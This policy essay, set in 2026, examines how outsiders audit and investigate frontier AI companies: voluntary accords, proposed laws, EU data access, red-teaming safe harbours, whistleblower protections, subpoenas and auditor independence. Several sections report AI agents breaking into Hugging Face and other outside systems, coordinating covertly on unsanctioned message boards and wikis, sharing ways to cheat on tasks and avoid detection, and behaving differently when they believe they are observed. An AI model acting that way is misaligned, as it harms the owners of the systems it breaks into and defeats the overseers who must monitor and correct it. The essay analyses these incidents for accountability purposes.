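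The best argument for a voluntary agreement is speed. The six companies agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois can require it, and they can change the terms as auditors learn what works. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had helped make the recommendations of an earlier House report on AI "obsolete". His remark is a fair warning against writing detailed rules too soon. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitments "a start", and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

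Critics doubt that competing companies will restrain themselves. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in how the companies compete would reduce the harm. Companies with something to hide are also the least likely to agree to a voluntary audit, and they are the ones a regulator would most want audited. The accord makes more sense as a trial of how to audit AI companies than as a substitute for mandatory audits, and it will be a poor trial if the companies don't share the results.

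### Proposals for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 77 days, so a wait of that length could give outsiders time for a serious examination if they had access from the first day.

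David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and Anthropic might gain if new rules held back its rivals. But a federal law could spare small companies, as the state laws largely do by applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the strongest new model most, and that could easily be Anthropic.

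A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress gives more reason to worry about the company's influence. Politico published the text in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

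Requiring auditors to be licensed would stop a company from hiring an unqualified or friendly auditor, but it could exclude small nonprofits that have done some of the best work so far. The court requirement is harder to defend, because the government would need strong evidence about a model it might not have been able to examine.

Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If the final version overrode the Illinois law without replacing it with an equally strong federal duty, it would remove the only state requirement for audits before the first audit took place.

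### What happens after a bad finding?

If an auditor in Illinois finds that a company released a model without a test that its framework required, the company has broken the law and the attorney general can seek a fine. There is no legal consequence for following a weak framework perfectly. The auditor can recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but the company doesn't have to reply. The White House accord goes further by committing companies to fix the problems that auditors find, though outsiders have no way to check that they do.

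The best evidence on how companies respond to outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They selected 211 unfavourable findings about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. They then looked for public evidence that a company or government had acted on them.

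| Group of findings | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly |
| All unfavourable findings the researchers tracked | 211 | 40 (19%) had some documented effect on policy, and 1 led to binding action |

To count as a response, a company's action had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding.

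This is a demanding test, so the 86% does not measure how often companies do nothing. A company might fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or include the fix in a general update without naming the evaluator. The sample also leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and never published, which companies may have handled better or worse. The researchers concluded only that there was limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders could attribute and verify.

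Even if companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 significant ones, or 43%, would still have gone without an adequate response. A public body also cannot tell whether a company acted on a particular finding. A regulator who reads that METR or AISI found a serious weakness therefore has to ask the company what it did next, and will usually have only the company's word for the answer.

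Companies can also ignore warnings from their own staff. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored employees who had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the models attacked Hugging Face. An outside auditor might have been harder to ignore, but only if someone with power over the company had received the auditor's report and expected the company to respond.

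The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The Illinois legislature could require a company to answer each of its auditor's findings in writing by a fixed date, and have the next year's auditor check the repairs. The company could keep sensitive details out of the public version, as long as the state received the full one. The state's emergency agency must already recommend improvements to the law, but its first report is not due until 1 January 2029, a year after the audits begin.

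## What can be learned without the company's permission?

Illinois will not require large AI developers to hire auditors until 2028, and until then outsiders in the United States mostly need a company's permission to examine its internal work. Even without permission, they can get some evidence from employees who report what they have seen. When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, the victim has its own records and prosecutors can demand the company's. European academics can also ask a regulator to make large online platforms share data, though this right barely applies to AI companies.

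### How European researchers can demand platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and places extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives academics a route to these services' private data. It opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, and has five steps:

1. A researcher applies through an EU portal, naming the data and explaining why the study needs them. The study must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or what the platform is doing about them.
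2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base vets the application. For most of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, show that the data will be safe and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide.
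3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to rule.
5. The researcher gets the data on terms the regulator has set. For sensitive records, these can include a secure environment in which the researcher runs the analysis but cannot take the raw data away.

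A platform would find it harder under these rules to keep changing its reasons for withholding material, as Roche did with the Tamiflu reports. The platform could still call much of the material a trade secret, but the regulator would decide whether to accept that. A platform that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The clearest results so far come from a weaker right in the same article, which covers data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. In October it had issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same subject. Studies of private data will take longer. Approval alone can take almost four months, so few could have been published in a journal by the end of 2026.

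No comparable right covers AI companies' usage data in general. The AI Act lets the Commission, but not academics, demand evidence from developers. The Digital Services Act may cover a few AI products. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold for a very large search engine, and the Commission began considering whether to treat it as one. A chatbot built into a platform that the law already covers, such as Grok on X, may also be covered. But researchers can ask only about systemic risks, so a labour economist probably couldn't use the law to check how much time ChatGPT saves its users. The law also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

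### Facebook's experiment with consent

Before this law, academics who wanted a platform's private data needed the platform's consent. The most ambitious project done with such consent studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, covered the costs but did not pay the 17 outside academics it worked with. The academics registered their analyses in advance and had final control over the papers' content, while Meta's staff handled the raw data.

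In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some consenting users from Meta's usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months.

Meta also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model for others. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how the systems worked, so the academics depended on the staff even to find out what to ask for. AI evaluators have the same problem, even when they have the right to publish freely.

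Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. They estimated that the untrustworthy share of the news users saw had fallen by roughly a quarter. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy news than usual, and readers could easily have assumed the result applied to the normal one. Meta said it had announced the emergency measures publicly. Guess and colleagues had also warned in their paper that the results might have been different outside a polarised election campaign. Still, the finding could mislead without anyone falsifying anything, because Meta could change the product during the study.

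Facebook had earlier given dozens of academics incorrect data on how people interacted with links. The data were supposed to cover all its American users but left out about half of them, those whose political leanings Facebook could not detect. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Giglietto could catch the error only because he had a second set of figures to compare, and outsiders seldom have one for an AI company's usage data.

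With a company's consent, researchers can run experiments, which give much better evidence of cause and effect than old records do. Meta, for example, let the academics change what thousands of people saw. Article 40 gives researchers data but no right to experiment on a platform's users.

### Testing products without being sued

Researchers can also test a public AI product without asking anyone, but doing so may break its terms of use. Companies commonly forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, and a researcher checking whether a chatbot will help with a crime looks much like someone planning to commit one. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

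A platform might enforce its rules on gathering data against researchers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers, saying that they had broken those rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make a legal promise and a technical one. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The legal promise was not to sue people for good-faith safety research if they followed reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and telling the company about dangerous flaws before publishing them. The technical promise was not to suspend their accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance to keep criminals from posing as them, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

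The vetting matters because a company that picks its own testers can leave out its critics. But a company can waive only its own legal claims. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. It is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias would count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on getting around digital locks, after concluding that most of the researchers' problems had other causes, such as the companies' terms of use. A statute could settle these questions for every company.

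A safe harbour would place little burden on companies and would probably lead to many more tests of public products. But researchers would still have only black-box access.

### What the law protects employees for saying

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Some described the company's own research on teenagers, in which 32% of girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook did not dispute that the documents were real, but argued that the research was small and that people were overstating it by applying the figure to teenage girls in general.

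That objection was fair, and Facebook could make it only because the research was now public. Haugen testified to the Senate, and later to the European Parliament while the EU was still negotiating the Digital Services Act. US securities law protects people who report suspected violations to the SEC, and Haugen's lawyers presented her disclosures as evidence that Facebook had misled investors. Employees of an AI company could try the same argument if they thought its prospectus was misleading, but the argument would not help them report a danger that the company had never lied about.

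California's SB 53 is meant to fill part of that gap. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

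An employee who sues the company over a punishment has to show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees, because companies can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

But SB 53 does not protect an engineer with no safety duties, and it would not protect most of the people who used Anthropic's contractor platforms during the months without bioweapon filters. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, but many dangerous things an AI company could do are legal.

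The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their managers, federal regulators or Congress about AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and then go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights. The bill went to a Senate committee and does not appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

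The ban on waivers responds to a practice that former OpenAI employees revealed in 2024. The company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the public learned of them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Wang was a programme manager. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators.

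OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

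The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

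Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who hands over secrets without permission, and if Wang kept reading an executive's email after the recruiting work ended, most employers would object. But OpenAI has not said what information anyone mishandled, or why three people, each with a different explanation, had to leave at the same time. Korbak's messages to METR would settle much of the dispute. METR has copies, but its agreement with OpenAI may prevent it from publishing them.

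SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak for anything he told METR, even about a catastrophic risk, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures. A complaint to a manager or the attorney general might have been protected. The law therefore gives less protection to conversations with outside evaluators, which the evaluators say are the ones they need most.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI's account differed from his in that case too.

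The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and it announced a new agreement with METR in November. Whether it gave evaluators much less access is harder to judge, given Apollo's later complaints. The letter also said that current employees were afraid to speak, and anyone OpenAI now approves to talk to an embedded evaluator will know what happened to Korbak.

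### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, so the public did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. A victim's records can show when an attack reached its systems and what the attackers did there, but not why the models did it or whether anyone at OpenAI had seen warning signs.

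OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.

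OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the transcripts coming from the last week. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the published report, whereas METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR had no chance to check OpenAI's own 37-page report, which came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

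OpenAI was also more cooperative than those terms suggest. It planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. It gave METR free access to its models, and METR used about $400,000 worth. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They said this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

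According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that in a proper inquiry into causes, investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggested narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts.

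By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company's own investigation, judged the behaviour misaligned and found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but outsiders would want to check the finding about concealment.

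### What two researchers found on a German website

Some of the most damaging evidence came from people with no access to OpenAI. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who also criticised the terms of OpenAI's pilot, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had turned it into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

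The researchers had to infer whose agents these were. About half used names that suggested OpenAI, but an agent can use any name. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The researchers also found stronger evidence: OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Separately, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

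An OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This may be right, but it shows the weakness of letting a company limit an investigation to one incident. METR could answer OpenAI's questions about July accurately without learning what OpenAI's agents had done in May. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim about its legal advisers was false.

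Six days later, six groups of independent investigators had identified more than ten further websites the agents had used, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models, Duball reports. The two counts measure different things, but the gap suggests how much outsiders can miss when they have only public traces. The outsiders were faster, though, and told the public about the German site before OpenAI did.

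### Who can compel the records?

Members of Congress began by asking OpenAI for information. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company asking for its logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to published reports. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs or disclosed how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. He also noted that OpenAI's tests had continued after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July.

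Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and when it first learned about the other websites. The researchers' evidence suggested that the company had known about the German site by June. An individual member of Congress cannot force a company to answer such questions, but a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce records or testify.

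State attorneys general moved faster. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) joined other states in a letter in August, then announced a subpoena on the 24th. California's attorney general followed in early October. Curi (2026) then reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Who asked | Date in 2026 | Form | Legal force |
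|---|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee leaders | 3 August | Request for a briefing | None |
| Casar | 10 August and 2 September | Letters | None |
| Alabama's attorney general | 24 August | Subpoena | Binding, unless a court narrows it |
| Blumenthal | 9 September | Letter | None |
| California's attorney general | Early October | Subpoena | Binding, unless a court narrows it |
| FTC | Reported 15 October | Subpoenas | Binding, unless a court narrows them |

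The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is far broader than METR's assignment. It demands all documents about the July intrusion and any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, and is not limited to particular weeks. OpenAI must supply drafts as well as final versions, preserve relevant records, and list anything it withholds as legally privileged and explain why. METR could say that OpenAI had redacted something but could not make the company justify each redaction to an official.

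One of Alabama's requests deserves more caution. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. Investigators need such witnesses, and an early written warning would be excellent evidence. But the request also makes the company list its internal critics. An investigator could reduce the danger by asking for the complaints first, with names removed, and letting employees come forward confidentially.

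Attorneys general use subpoenas to look for violations of the law, so their investigators may not ask what caused the models' behaviour if the answer would not affect a case. The company's lawyers will control what its staff say, and the public may see nothing until a settlement or trial. No records from these subpoenas appear to have become public by early December.

Aviation has a better arrangement. After a crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and interview witnesses, and it publishes what it thinks caused the accident. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less reason to fight it. Nothing similar exists for AI. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation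 of the Hugging Face attack. The FTC's inquiry may cover part of what they requested, but the FTC was set up to protect consumers and has no standing team that studies AI accidents.

### Reliability, coverage and cost

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether OpenAI's managers ignored warnings before the attack. An employee who was in the meeting could answer at once, but might misremember it or have a grudge. Emails would be more reliable. The regulator can subpoena them, but a broad subpoena may produce a million pages in which the warning is easy to miss. The employee can tell investigators which week's emails to read. Haugen was so effective because she brought the documents with her.

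Research access would be useless for that question, but it is the most reliable way to find out how a product affects large numbers of people, because other teams can repeat the analysis. If legislators extended something like Article 40 to AI companies and widened it beyond systemic risks, research access would be the right way to check OpenAI's estimate of how much time its AI saves. Incident investigations can be just as thorough about one event. But they begin only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, so a regulator who relied on them would learn little about dangerous practices that had not yet hurt anybody.

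Academics who apply for data risk mainly their time, and testers without a safe harbour may lose their accounts. Employees can lose their jobs, their shares and perhaps their careers, and the three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs without a public explanation that anyone could check. Legislators could reduce the risk to employees by also letting them lawfully report a serious danger to independent evaluators the company has engaged. Companies would give up very little, because these evaluators are already bound to keep secrets.

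## Who chooses and pays the reviewers, and how much does it matter?

An AI company usually chooses the outsiders who examine it, and sometimes pays them too. Illinois will allow both when its audits begin. The best evidence on how this affects a reviewer's findings comes from western India, where four economists changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid, then checked whether the auditors told the truth.

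### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which plants could shop around for a lenient report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

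The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
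4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest people.

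The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. They had reason to worry about an accurate report, since the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Before the experiment, Gujarat already had accreditation and rotation, but auditors still made up readings. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

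### How much of this applies to AI?

An AI company that dislikes a reviewer's report can invite a different reviewer the next year, just as a factory can, but the solution used for factories would be harder to apply to AI companies.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted the new kind of work than the researchers needed. But few organisations can review an advanced AI company, and they specialise in different things, so a random draw might pick one with the wrong expertise. For example, it might assign Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, to check whether managers followed their own launch policy.

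The re-checkers in Gujarat could also measure the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment. AI reviewers have no such settled measurement. METR's own analyses of Anthropic's progress gave very different speed-ups, so a second team could get a different answer even if METR had been careful and honest. Unlike boiler smoke, a model may also respond to who is testing it. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce found in August that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average.

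Paying AI reviewers for accuracy could do harm. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, their safest choice would be to use the same method as that team, even if the method was bad.

Random re-checks would work better for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a company's filters ran on all its traffic or how many times it ran a test. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. But an AI reviewer might do only two audits a year, and a regulator who re-checked one audit in five would miss both 64% of the time. Re-checking a fifth of the findings in every audit would make more sense.

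The largest difference is that Gujarat had the legal power to shut a plant that failed to submit an audit, while AI reviewers mostly need the company's permission to get access. Even in Gujarat, around 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Paying AI reviewers from a central pool would make them financially independent of the company, but the company would still control their access.

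### What the evaluators depend on

METR shows why the distinction matters, because it already has independent funding. It is a nonprofit that relies on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

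METR benefits from free use of AI companies' models. It could now afford to pay for that use, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's offices.

METR has been frank about how this affects its work. In its pilot exercise with four companies in February and March, any company could withdraw before approving the release of its information, without readers knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced this design. It also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as most careful writers would. The lack of comparisons is a more serious loss, because a regulator with limited staff would want to know which of the four companies to visit first.

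METR stands by its conclusions, and its experience with Anthropic suggests that a reviewer can criticise a company without ending the relationship. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May, and three months later the company gave it access for eleven weeks. But METR is the best-known organisation in the field, and excluding it would have looked bad. Some reviewers also depend less on these relationships. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

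Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks for a fair market fee for its work. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on its findings, and any separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) gives this argument some support, reporting that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

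The new structure creates a conflict that METR does not have. Apollo is building tools to monitor AI agents, and its priority customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. It could therefore be judging a company's monitoring while hoping to sell that company a better monitor. Its published conflict rules do not mention product sales. Apollo has reserved a board seat for a "mission director" who is independent of Apollo and its funders, and gave it to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board currently has only three seats, so the other two directors can outvote him. Still, Apollo's commercial interests did not stop it from complaining publicly about OpenAI in December.

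Transluce is a nonprofit and, like METR, is working at OpenAI unpaid. The commercial firms, like Gujarat's auditors, are assessing their own customers. Accenture also plans to invest alongside Anthropic, so it has much more to lose than a fee.

Donors can also have power over reviewers. Epoch AI, which designed the index behind METR's main estimate at Anthropic, received a single gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, according to Epoch's *Funders*. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a start-up grant to Apollo from the same funder, under its former name. There is no sign that the funder has tried to influence a finding, but an evaluator that relied on one donor for most of its budget would find it hard to ignore that donor's views about which risks matter.

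### Are the evaluators too close to effective altruism?

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

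Some reviewers have personal ties to AI companies. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and Tom Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. That is a fair answer about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to a new assignment at OpenAI, and it would help to know whether the same investigator is working on it.

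METR also replies that it takes no money from the companies. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both replies concern closeness to the companies and don't address effective altruism.

A reviewer with friends at a company might be too lenient, while one who fears AI might exaggerate the danger. Neither bias easily explains METR's review in May, which criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AISI, none of which belongs to the movement.

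The movement's outlook probably has more influence on which subjects evaluators choose. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI, so it is unlikely to spend much time studying whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether ChatGPT saves office workers an hour a day. A public body could correct for this by paying others to study those questions, without excluding METR from the work it does well.

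### Accountants or AI researchers?

The White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, so Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest, and independent checks on the quality of their work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements would probably bring the firm business. Desai argues that auditors have spent decades developing standards for competence and independence, and that a firm shouldn't review controls it helped to design.

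Desai doesn't attack the safety nonprofits by name, but the argument implies that they lack the discipline of a regulated profession. Some evidence supports this. METR once published a post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to say it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything. It also reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that looks after companies' secrets has to expect such attempts. Apollo is working towards formal security certification, which suggests it sees some value in the auditors' approach.

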